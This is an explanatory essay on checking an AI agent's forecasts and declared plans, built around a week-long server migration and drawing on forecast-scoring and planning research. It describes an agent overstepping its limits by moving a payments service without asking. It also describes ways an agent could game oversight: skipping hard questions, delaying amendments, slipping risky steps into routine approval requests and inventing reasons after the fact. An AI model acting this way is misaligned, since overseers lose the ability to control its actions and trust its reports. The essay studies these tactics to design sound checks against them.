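An average score doesn't distinguish between two kinds of fault. An agent may be poorly calibrated, stating probabilities that don't match how often things happen, or it may discriminate poorly, failing to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

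Take an invented record of 100 forecasts in which the agent only ever said 0.9 or 0.6:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |

Murphy's formula is Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each row. Here it is half of 0.1² plus half of 0.2², or 0.025. Despite the name, a lower figure is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each row's frequency and the overall frequency of 0.6. Both rows are 0.2 away from it, so resolution is 0.04, and a higher figure is better. Uncertainty, which depends only on the events, is the overall frequency times its complement, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, the same as the average of the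 100 individual scores.

By comparison, an agent that forecasts 0.6 every time has perfect calibration and no resolution, and it scores 0.24. The first agent is overconfident but still more useful, because its forecasts separate likely successes from doubtful ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative. A principal who looks only at calibration will therefore favour agents that always forecast the average success rate.

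Poor calibration is also easier to repair. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the reliability term equals the improvement from replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency. If the principal reads this agent's 0.9 as 0.8 and its 0.6 as 0.4, the score improves from 0.225 to 0.20. Zhu and Ebert point out that no such correction can improve resolution. The principal must assume that the agent will be overconfident next month in the same way as last month. Brier's data show similar overconfidence. In one series of 85 forecasts, it rained after only about half of those that gave rain a probability of 0.8 or more.

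Machine learning researchers often report two other measures. One, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. For the invented record, the error is half of 0.1 plus half of 0.2, or 0.15. The measure is unreliable when bins hold few forecasts. If a bin holds only one forecast, of 0.8, its gap will be either 0.2 or 0.8, however well calibrated the agent is.

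The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures only discrimination. For each possible threshold, the curve plots the share of successes with forecasts at or above it against the share of failures that did. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 if the agent can't tell successes from failures and 1 if it always ranks successes above failures. For the invented record, it is 0.71. Halving every probability the agent stated would leave this figure unchanged, even though it would change the agent's calibration a lot.

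### Easy weeks, hard weeks and a baseline

Suppose that in an easy week every event has a 95% chance of happening, and one agent forecasts 0.95 for each. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0475. In a hard week, half the events have a 70% chance and half have a 30% chance. A second agent knows which are which and forecasts each probability correctly, so its expected score is 0.21. This agent knows much more than the first, yet its expected score is over four times as high. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations.

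To help with this, the principal can score a simple baseline forecast on the same events and compare it with the agent's. If the baseline is 0.95 in the easy week and 0.5 in the hard one, the agent scores no better than the baseline in the easy week and 0.04 better per forecast in the hard one. Brier made this comparison for ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale. Forecasting a 0.2 chance of rain every time, as past weather might have suggested, would have scored 0.44.

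Meteorologists usually divide the gain by the baseline's loss to get a "skill score", which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that matches the baseline. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that this division generally makes a proper score improper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misstating one's beliefs fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. A check-in may have only a few forecasts, so it is safer to use the difference in losses without dividing. The score then stays proper because the agent's statements don't affect the baseline's loss.

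The baseline should be hard to beat. Siegert studied forecasts of European summer temperatures made up to three months ahead, which had an average error score of 0.138. A forecast based on the historical spread of temperatures scored 0.22, but one based on the previous summer scored 0.18, which cut the forecasts' apparent advantage over the baseline by about half. For the migration, the principal could start with the share of earlier moves that finished on time. A stronger baseline would be a second model that reads the filed plan and makes its own forecasts. Any gain over that would suggest that the agent's forecasts use information an outsider couldn't work out from the filing.

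Someone other than the agent should also choose the questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a true probability between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, for example, she should skip anything between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent protecting its average would therefore forecast only near-certainties, which are the forecasts the principal needs least.

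Statistical adjustment can partly correct for forecasters having answered different questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes such an adjustment for ForecastBench, a benchmark on which people and language models compete. The adjustment estimates how hard each question was and reduces the penalty for doing badly on hard ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls this a serious attempt, but objects that the human experts answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024 while newer models answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment has an interest in how those experts compare with the models, but the same objection would apply if a principal compared this week's agent with one that did a different job in the spring.

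### How many forecasts a verdict needs

Suppose an agent keeps saying 0.8 about events that really happen 60% of the time. How long does it take to notice? The principal wants to accuse an honest agent no more than 5% of the time and to catch the overconfident one 80% of the time. The usual normal approximation gives the number of independent forecasts as

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 28.6,

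which rounds up to 29. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In practice, the principal would doubt the agent if 19 or fewer of the 29 events occurred. An honest agent would expect about 23.

At one forecast a week, this takes more than half a year, and the developer may well have replaced the underlying model by then. Smaller faults take longer to detect. If the true rate is 0.7, the principal needs 109 forecasts, or about two years of weekly check-ins.

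Filing more forecasts each Monday helps only up to a point, because their outcomes can be correlated. The agent could file 30 in a week by forecasting, for each of the ten services, whether it will move on time, how long it will be down and whether its tests will pass. But a single fault at the new host could make a dozen of those forecasts wrong. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation r, n forecasts carry about as much information on the agent's average success rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 30 forecasts are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, so the principal would need about seven weeks, rather than one, to get the information that 30 independent forecasts would give. At that correlation, even a million forecasts filed on one Monday would be equivalent to no more than five independent ones.

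Spreading the forecasts through the week works better. If the agent files each forecast after the last one has resolved, it can take the fault at hour 20 into account at hour 21. A well-calibrated agent's errors are then uncorrelated, because it should already have allowed for any pattern in its past errors. The coding agents of Ge and colleagues, which forecast each action just before taking it, come close to this. However, a forecast filed on Wednesday comes too late for the principal's decision on Monday. Small forecasts may also have little bearing on what the principal cares about. For example, an agent could predict every test result correctly without knowing whether the migration will finish on time.

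Pooling the records of many copies of the same agent at different firms would build up evidence faster. The copies share a model and so probably share its blind spots, but a fault at one firm's host would not affect the copies at other firms.

### Rare, severe harms

In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the United States had been correct. Tornadoes are so rare that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would also have been right nearly every time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats Finley's report as an important event in the history of checking forecasts.

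Proper scores are better than a count of correct answers, but they still barely measure skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, and her average Brier score is about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some skill on the coin flips, and he gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1. If the rare events are disasters, the principal would much rather have the first forecaster, despite her worse score.

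If the real chance of destroying something irreplaceable, such as the lost invoices, is 1% a week and the agent puts it at 0.1%, this tenfold error raises its expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Forecasting 0.6 for an ordinary deadline when the true probability is 0.8 raises it by 0.04, about 500 times as much. *The problem with the Brier score* makes a related complaint, that when an event has a true probability of 0.1, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected score than one of 0.25. The logarithmic score is a good deal better here, since its penalty for a forecast of 0 is unlimited if the event occurs. It also reduces the ratio between the deadline and invoice penalties from about 500 to between six and seven.

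But no scoring formula can make up for too little data. If the true risk of harm is 1% a week, the agent has a 59% chance of getting through a year without the harm occurring, and in such a year its forecast of 0.1% will score slightly better than a correct forecast of 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the weekly risk is below 1%, the principal would need 299 consecutive weeks without an incident, which is nearly six years. To show that it is below 0.1% would take more than 57 years.

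Giving the question more weight doesn't solve this. If the principal multiplies the score on irreplaceable data by 1,000, the rule stays proper as long as the weight is fixed in advance, but the total then depends almost entirely on whether the disaster has happened yet. Scoring only the weeks when something went badly wrong is worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that evaluating forecasts only when extreme outcomes occur gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate the chance of them. An agent whose outage forecasts are scored only in weeks with an outage would score best by predicting an outage every week.

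Near misses happen more often than disasters, so forecasts about them build a record sooner. The agent could forecast how many of its deletions a safeguard will block. The principal then has to assume that near misses and disasters have the same causes, which may not be true. Restricting what the agent may do is a more practical way to deal with the disasters themselves. The principal can require approval before the agent erases any disk, which protects the invoices whether the weekly risk is 1% or 0.1%.

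## The case for treating the plan as provisional, and rules for changing it

An agent that files a plan on Monday may learn things by Wednesday that it could not have known when it filed. For example, a clerk may have moved the firm's invoices to a disk the agent planned to erase. If the principal penalizes departures from the plan, the agent has an incentive to act on outdated information.

Even a small penalty for departing from a plan does harm. An agent that treats each departure as a $200 loss will pass up any change that would save the firm $150. The principal never hears of the lost saving, because an agent that follows its plan has nothing to explain. The penalty also encourages vague plans. It is hard to depart from a plan to "move the services in whatever order seems best", so an agent that wants a clean record will file plans like that, and the principal learns very little from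 them.

Scoring only the forecasts would avoid this, but the principal would lose the plan's advance notice of risky steps. The remaining option is to keep the plan, expect the agent to change it, and judge how it does so. That raises the question of what a plan is good for if the agent may abandon it.

### Plans that leave things open

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives designers of artificial agents a reason to have their agents plan. Thinking takes time, and the world can change meanwhile, so an agent that kept weighing all its options would fail to keep up with events. A plan spares it most of that work. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there, ignore options that would make her miss it, and arrange the rest of her day on the assumption that she will go.

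A plan can only do this if it is fairly stable. It should also be partial, because nobody can foresee all the details. A person can plan to buy a book without deciding which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. Because she makes the plan with incomplete knowledge, she must sometimes be willing to reconsider it.

Bratman and colleagues use a filter to keep plans stable while still allowing revision. If a new option conflicts with the plan, the agent dismisses it without further thought, unless the option meets one of several conditions the designer set in advance. If it does, the agent weighs the option against the plan and may still keep the plan.

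These conditions are hard to choose well. Bratman and colleagues imagine Rosie, a robot that goes to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer screen and finds that someone has turned the contrast off. Reconsidering is worthwhile here, because turning a knob is much easier than fitting a new tube. In a second version, Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired and, after a complicated comparison, decides to repair it. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but Rosie would have done better to skip the comparison, fit the new tube and go on to its next job. In a third, Rosie ignores a spare tube that is slightly better than the one it brought. Whether this was a mistake depends on what else Rosie could have done in the time needed to compare them.

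No set of conditions prevents both kinds of error. If Rosie reconsiders less often, it wastes less time but misses more opportunities. Reconsidering whenever an expensive part is at stake may be a good policy even though it sometimes wastes an afternoon. A principal therefore can't conclude from one bad result that an agent's policy for changing its plans is bad. Postponing two services after a fault may have been right even if the new host recovered ten minutes later.

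Rosie's plans only have to help Rosie, but other people can also make arrangements based on a filed plan, which gives the agent another reason to keep to it. For example, the accounts department may have scheduled its month-end work for Wednesday because the agent plans to move the department's software on Thursday.

### How often to reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by moving tiles into holes. The holes appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets. They compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still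 good. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they stopped heading for holes that had disappeared.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack used a more complex Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, but the gap was modest and was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate. Commitment helped most at intermediate rates. Pollack's explanation is that faster change leaves less time to think, which favours commitment, but also makes each missed opportunity a bigger loss.

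In both experiments, commitment lost value when the world changed very fast, but only Kinny and Georgeff found that it became a handicap. This may be because Pollack's filter had an override, so even a very committed agent could drop its plan for something important enough, while Kinny and Georgeff's fully bold agent could not. If so, an agent should have firm plans with a few well-chosen exceptions.

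Tileworld is deliberately artificial, and its agents have no principal who needs to know what they will do. The results still suggest that the time spent reconsidering is a weak reason to hold a migration agent to its plan. If the agent reconsiders only when a monitor reports a fault, and this happens once or twice in 40 hours, it will lose a few minutes of work. The stronger reasons to hold it to the plan are that the principal needs to know what the agent will do and to be able to object.

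### How often scientists keep to their plans

Psychologists who preregister their studies rarely follow the plan exactly. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked at every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because it was unclear which document was final or because the plan lacked basic details. They compared the other 27 with the published studies on six points, such as the sample size and the statistical analysis.

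Two of the 27 studies had no departures from their plans, and one disclosed all of its departures. Each of the other 24 had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose, and nine of those disclosed none. Changes to the analysis were the most common, and five studies disclosed all of these changes while 13 did not. Five studies disclosed all of their changes to the rules for excluding participants, and 12 did not.

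Some of these departures were trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and reported it. When Claesen and colleagues contacted the researchers, some said that a journal's reviewers had asked for the change, and others said that the plan contained a typing error. Several considered it standard practice to remove duplicate internet addresses, so they had left that step out of either the plan or the article. Claesen and colleagues stress that departures are not evidence of manipulation, and that following a flawed plan exactly would be bad statistical judgment.

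Claesen and colleagues also admit that their method was unfair in recording no departure when a plan was too vague to show whether the study had departed from it. A principal who only counts departures will make the same error. They cite a review of 20 gambling studies in which the reviewers could not determine adherence for 40.6% of the items they tried to score, because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, gave too little detail.

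Studies with larger samples found similar results. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies omitted a planned hypothesis, 57% added one and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed departures. Claesen and colleagues had expected researchers to improve with practice. The gambling review found improvement between 2017 and 2020, but the 2024 study found no change over time.

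If researchers made these changes to get better results, the added and changed hypotheses should have been statistically significant more often than the others. The 2023 study tested this and did not find sufficient evidence for it. So a high rate of departures doesn't by itself mean that people are serving their own interests. But when departures are common, a check-in that treats every one as a fault will probably find one every week, and the principal will soon stop paying attention to them.

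### Which reasons justify a change

Lakens (2024), in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration*, discusses five situations in which a researcher may have to depart from a plan. He writes about statistical analysis, but each has a fairly close counterpart in the migration:

| Situation | Example in the migration |
|---|---|
| An unforeseen event | The new host develops a fault at hour 20 |
| An error in the plan | One of the ten services no longer exists |
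| Missing information | The plan names a service that runs in two copies, and doesn't say which to move |
| A false assumption that nobody had tested | Two services that the plan moves on different days turn out to work only when they are on the same host |
| A supporting hypothesis that proves false | The test that should confirm each move passes even when the service is down |

A change made for a reason on this list may still be a bad one. Lakens asks researchers to consider how the change affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A test is severe if it would probably have exposed the claim as false if the claim were false. Validity here means that the conclusion follows from the evidence, which it may not if the planned analysis rests on an assumption that the data violate. A change can improve validity and reduce severity at the same time, because a researcher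 who chooses a more suitable analysis after seeing the data has also had a chance to choose a more flattering one.

A check-in tests the claim that the agent did its job. If the agent discovers that its test passes even when a service is down, and replaces it with one that fails in that case, the check becomes more severe and the conclusion more valid. If it decides at hour 39 that "moved" includes services it has copied to the new host but not switched on, the check becomes less severe and the conclusion less valid. Postponing the two services doesn't change how severe the check is, because the forecast about all ten still fails.

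Rubin (2025) argues against Lakens that if researchers may depart from a registered procedure whenever they see a good reason in the data, nobody knows how often the procedure, including the departures, would produce a false success. Readers then can't judge the severity of the test any better than they could for an unregistered study. This objection is strongest when the change is based on the data, and weaker when the reason is independent of the results, such as a fault that the host reported before the agent knew how the week would turn out.

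In *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic doubt. They argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. If that link is weak, fixing the analysis in advance does little to help, and there is little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to a better theory.

By the same reasoning, a detailed plan for a job that nobody understands yet is mostly guesswork, and departures from it show only that the guesses were wrong. An agent looking for the cause of an intermittent fault can't usefully file its steps in advance. This objection doesn't apply to a limit such as "leave the payments service alone", which protects the firm whether or not anyone understands the fault.

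### Four rules for changing a plan

The agent can file some changes in advance as branches, such as postponing the affected services if the new host develops a fault. The principal then sees both the condition and the response before the week starts. But five independent yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and no agent will think of everything that might happen. An agent can also abuse branches by filing so many that almost any action fits one of them, or by using a condition that it judges for itself, such as "if conditions require". The condition should depend on a record that the agent doesn't control, such as the host's own report of a fault lasting more than 30 minutes. In a less demanding kind of branch, like the conditions in Rosie's filter, the agent states only when it will reconsider and leaves the decision open.

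When something happens that the plan's branches don't cover, the agent files an amendment giving the change and the reason for it before acting, and the original plan stays in the record. PsychArchives, an archive for psychological research, describes a similar rule in *Update your preregistration*. Researchers who have not yet had access to their data can submit a new version, which gets its own time stamp, and the old version remains available. Once they have had access, they report any changes in a separate document on departures. The cutoff for an agent is when it takes the changed action, and an entry filed after that counts only as an explanation.

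Amending is quick because the agent doesn't wait for an answer, but for the same reason it protects the principal very little. An agent could file an amendment a minute before each action and finish the week with no undeclared departures, even though the principal had learned nothing from Monday's plan. To catch this, the principal should compare the week's work with both the original and amended plans, and check how long before each action the amendment was filed. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. If a service starts corrupting data, the agent should stop it before filing an amendment.

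Many changes don't need a filing if the plan gives the agent freedom within limits. It might allow moves in any order as long as the agent spends no more than $5,500, moves no other service and deletes nothing. This is a partial plan in the sense of Bratman and colleagues. The principal gives up knowing the individual steps, and someone has to get the limits right beforehand. An agent can keep to every limit and still do damage if the limits have a gap, or if many permitted steps add up to something nobody would have permitted. A list of what the agent may touch leaves fewer gaps than a list of what it may not, because anything nobody thought of, such as the payments service, is then off limits. Unlike the other rules, some limits can be enforced by software. An agent without the password for the payments service can't move it, whatever reason it gives.

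For changes beyond the limits, the agent has to ask for fresh approval. This is the only one of the four rules under which a person considers the change before it happens, and it is also the slowest. If the agent could do nothing else while waiting, ten requests in a week with an average wait of three hours would take up 30 of the 40 hours. Frequent requests also lead people to approve without reading, as researchers on authorization have noted. An agent can exploit that by putting a risky step in the middle of a routine request, or by calling a choice urgent when it could wait until morning. It helps to require the request to state what will happen if the principal says no, and whether the agent can undo the step later.

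The rules work better together than separately. A filing for the migration could combine them like this:

> Move the ten listed services in any order by 17:00 on Friday. Spend no more than $5,500, move no other service and delete nothing. If the new host reports a fault lasting over 30 minutes, postpone moving the services on the affected machines and continue with the rest. Before making any other change within these limits, file it with the reason. Ask before going beyond them, and leave the services concerned as they are until you get an answer.

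Under this filing, postponing two services after the fault at hour 20 is part of the plan if the fault lasted long enough and affected the machines those services were due to run on. The $5,100 bill is within the limit, though it still counts against the spending forecast. Moving the payments service without asking is a breach.

### Scoring a changed forecast

On Monday, the agent gave a probability of 0.8 to moving all ten services by Friday. If it lowers this to 0.1 after the fault at hour 20, the principal has two forecasts to score. The agent doesn't finish the move by Friday, so the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the second gets 0.01, where lower is better.

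A reasonable way to combine them is to weight each forecast by the time for which it stood. Each was in force for 20 of the 40 hours, so the score is

(20 × 0.64 + 20 × 0.01) / 40 = 0.325.

The alternative of scoring only the last version looks generous to an agent that learns, but it gives the agent no reason to share what it has learned promptly:

| When the agent cuts its forecast to 0.1 | Score of the last version | Time-averaged score |
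|---|---|---|
| Hour 20 | 0.01 | 0.325 |
| Hour 30 | 0.01 | 0.483 |
| Hour 39 | 0.01 | 0.624 |
| Never | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An agent scored on the last version of its plan can file anything on Monday, wait until the result is nearly certain, and then amend the plan. It usually gains by waiting, since it knows more each hour. Meanwhile, the principal may be telling customers that all ten services will be ready on Friday. With time-averaged scoring, each hour of delay in this example worsens the score by about 0.016.

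The time-averaged score also preserves the incentive to be honest, provided the agent can't affect the outcome. Each hour has a fixed weight, and the agent gets its best expected Brier score for that hour by stating what it believes at the time.

Each hour's weight must stay fixed even if the event happens early. Suppose data can be lost only at the end of the first hour, with a true probability of 0.1, and the agent's forecast for that hour is p. If the principal averages only over the hours before the question is settled, p determines the whole score when the data is lost. Otherwise the agent can forecast zero from then on, and the first hour counts for only one fortieth of the score if the question stays open until Friday. The agent's expected loss is then 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p²/40, which is lowest when p is about 0.82, although an honest forecast would be 0.1. Dividing by 40 in every case,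 and counting the hours after the event as zero loss, removes the reason to exaggerate.

Even a correct time-averaged score reflects luck as well as skill, because it depends on when the news arrives. With a fault at hour 38, an agent that amended its forecast at once would still score about 0.61. The principal should also record the time between the fault and the amendment, to measure how promptly the agent reported what it knew. Monday's forecast should also be scored separately, at 0.64, because it was the one the principal had when authorizing the week.

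### Telling a justified change from drift

The two postponed services and the payments service look alike in a count of departures, but the evidence about them is very different. The fault at hour 20 came from outside, and the host's records show when it began. The principal can check whether the agent postponed the services after that, whether they were due to run on the affected machines, and whether they were still on schedule at hour 19. If all of this is true, the agent's own account hardly matters. There is no recorded cause for the change to the payments service. The agent may have had a good reason, or it may have drifted, meaning it gradually moved away from its instructions without a reason the principal would accept.

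Asking the agent doesn't settle this, since it can write a plausible explanation for either case. Pointing to something in the logs isn't enough either. If a monitor records one minor event every four hours on average, at random times, there is about a 39% chance of at least one in the two hours before any given action. With ten such monitors, the chance is over 99%. An agent that looks for its reason afterwards will nearly always find one, much as a researcher with enough outcomes to choose from will find a significant result. A cause that the agent named in a branch on Monday is much better evidence, because the agent couldn't pick it from events that had already happened.

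An explanation that arrives on Friday can still be checked if it is specific. For example, the agent might say it moved the payments service because that service depends on the customer database, which was one of the ten. The principal can check the configuration files for that dependency. If it exists, the log should show that the agent read those files before the move. If the agent first opened them an hour later, the dependency may justify the move but can't have been the reason for it. The principal can also check whether the agent did the same with other services that depend on the database.

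When the agent is software, the principal can go further and rerun the decision. The principal restores a copy of the agent to its state just before the move, in a simulation of the firm's systems, and runs it with and without the dependency. A language model's choices vary between runs, so one attempt would prove little. But if the agent moves the payments service in 15 of 20 runs with the dependency and 14 of 20 without it, the dependency probably had little to do with the decision. The test is expensive, and the simulation may omit whatever prompted the move, so the test makes sense only for departures that could have done serious harm.

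Some drift only becomes visible over several weeks. The principal can check whether departures without a recorded cause improved the figures the agent is judged on more often than departures with one. This is the same kind of test as the one for added hypotheses in psychology, and it needs a fair number of cases. Drift can also go unnoticed if each Monday's plan starts from the previous week's amended version. An agent that starts with ten services and adds one a week will be responsible for 15 after five weeks, but no single check-in will have shown more than one addition. Comparing each week with the original assignment as well would show all five.

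## Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

A principal who approves a plan on Monday relies on the agent to do roughly what the plan lists. If agents seldom follow their plans, the approval means little, and moving the payments service will be one of dozens of departures. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents keep to plans, though on tasks far shorter than a week-long migration.

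### Plans that agents write for themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues took tasks from four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. ALFWorld simulates a household in text, where the agent might have to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena contain tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified contains reported bugs in real software. For each task, a model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop, taking one action, looking at the result and choosing the next. The model could see its plan but didn't have to follow it.

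A rule-based program then searched the actions for each step of the plan, leaving out steps that called for no action. It counted a plan as kept only if it found all the remaining steps in the declared order. These are the shares of runs that passed:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
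| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. The paper's main text gives 66% to 69% for WebArena, but the detailed results, shown here, range from 42% to 68%. The detailed results are probably more reliable because they list each model separately.

Agents kept longer plans much less often. In ALFWorld, they kept between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Part of this drop is expected, because a single missing step fails the whole plan. An agent that carries out each step with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, keeps a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. The Mind2Web results are close to what a constant rate per step would produce. In ALFWorld, two of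 the three models did worse on longer plans than a constant rate would predict, perhaps because the tasks were harder or because the agents ran into the limit of 24 actions per task.

A principal would learn very little about a 40-hour week from an all-or-nothing check, because even an agent that kept each of 100 entries with probability 0.98 would keep the whole plan only 13% of the time.

It is also hard to judge whether an agent kept its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. In one run, the agent planned to put a pillow on the sofa and then fetch a second one. It tried to pick up both at once, put one on the sofa and went back for the other. Reasonable people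 could disagree about whether that followed the plan. A migration is easier to judge, because a service either is or isn't on the new host's list.

All three models are openly available and small or medium-sized, so the percentages may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026. A stronger model might stick to longer plans, but it would also get longer jobs.

### Software that enforces the plan

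Oota and colleagues also replaced the ordinary loop with programs that impose a structure on the work. One runs a fixed list of steps, and another revises the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical program splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. A search program has the model write several plans, tries each from a fresh start and uses a judge model to pick the best run.

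With DeepSeek, the share of ALFWorld tasks solved rose from 48% in the ordinary loop to 92% under the search program, and the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 36% to 44% under the hierarchical program. Each was the best of four programs on that benchmark, chosen after the results were in, and the search program made about three attempts per task. To test the effect of the extra attempts, the researchers ran the loop three times without a plan, using the same judge, and it solved 53% of the ALFWorld tasks. The hierarchical program solved 84% without trying rival plans from a fresh start, so repeated attempts can't explain most of the gain. But on Mind2Web, DeepSeek solved 5.7% of tasks with its best program and 5.8% in the loop without a plan.

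A migration agent could not use the search program on the real systems, because it cannot reset the payments service and try again, but it could use the other programs. A program that gives the agent access to one service at a time, and never to the payments service, would make some departures from its plan much harder.

An agent made to follow its steps in order may still not finish them. On SWE-bench, the program with a fixed list completed its whole plan in 1% of DeepSeek's runs, yet it solved about 37% of the tasks, so many of the planned steps were evidently unnecessary. The results are mixed on whether an agent should be free to revise its plan. Revising after each step worked better than a fixed list for all three models in ALFWorld, but worse for two of the three on SWE-bench.

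A judge model rated ALFWorld plans without seeing how the runs turned out, and its ratings had almost no relation to success, with correlations no higher than 0.18. Most of the plans got high ratings, so the ratings varied little, which may partly explain the weak correlation. Still, a principal who reads the plan on Monday may be able to spot a forbidden step without being able to tell whether the plan will work.

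### A formula for compliance

Like the paper's grading instructions, the rule-based check that Oota and colleagues used would overlook the payments service. It would fail an agent for postponing two services after a fault.

Liu and colleagues count additions too. Their coding agents had instructions to follow four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and validate the fix. The researchers sorted each action into a phase and calculated three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

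- Coverage = planned phases that occurred / planned phases.
- Order = the largest number of phases that first occurred in the planned order / planned phases.
- Fidelity = planned phases / all the different phases that were either planned or performed.

An agent that reproduces the bug before looking for the code, then follows the rest of the plan in order, scores 3/4 for order. The combined score is the geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3), so a high score on one measure can't fully make up for a low score on another.

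For the migration, each service can stand in for a phase. The agent moved eight of the ten, so coverage is 0.8. Order is also 0.8, even though the eight moved in the planned sequence, because a missing service counts against both measures. The payments service makes eleven different services, so fidelity is 10/11, or 0.91. The combined score is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 10/11)^(1/3) ≈ 0.83.

If the agent had left the payments service alone, it would have scored 0.86, so the departure that matters most lowers its score by only 0.03. An agent that moved all ten services and the payments service would score 0.97, well above the score of an agent that postponed two services for a good reason and touched nothing else. An addition lowers the score less in a longer plan. An agent that completed all 100 entries of a plan in order and made one forbidden addition would score 0.997.

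Liu and colleagues designed the measure to study how agents repair software, where an extra phase rarely does much harm, so it would be a poor way to decide whether an agent should keep its permissions.

### Plans that someone else wrote

The agents were given these plans in their instructions, so the results measure how well agents follow directions, not how well they keep to plans they declare themselves. The results are still useful for check-ins, because a principal may edit a plan before approving it, and the agent must then follow a plan that is only partly its own.

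Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small with the standard plan, with no plan, and with six variants that removed, added, reordered or repeated phases. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, though it clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. They suggest that repetition helps because the plan has to compete with accumulating file contents and error messages. A plan filed on Monday would have much more to compete with by Thursday, so it would make sense to show it to the agent again before each service.

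Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, and removing just one phase could lower it more. Some of the damage from removing a phase had little to do with planning. For example, when the plan left out reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-R1 began writing its commands in the wrong format in 349 of 497 tasks. Adding a sensible step could also lower the success rate. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when told to run the existing tests first, probably because their long output distracted it from the bug.

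On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. That comparison covers only 31 tasks, chosen because at least one of the models could solve them. The agents often went back and forth between reading and changing code, and never got to validating the fix.

Two of the models complied significantly more in runs that solved the problem. GPT-5 mini tended to comply slightly less in those runs, apparently because it skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. Each model also solved some problems only when it had no plan. In the cases that recurred across repeated runs, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test, which it then kept trying to satisfy. So a low compliance score can mean that the agent lost track of its instructions, that the task was easy, or that the agent was right to ignore a bad step.

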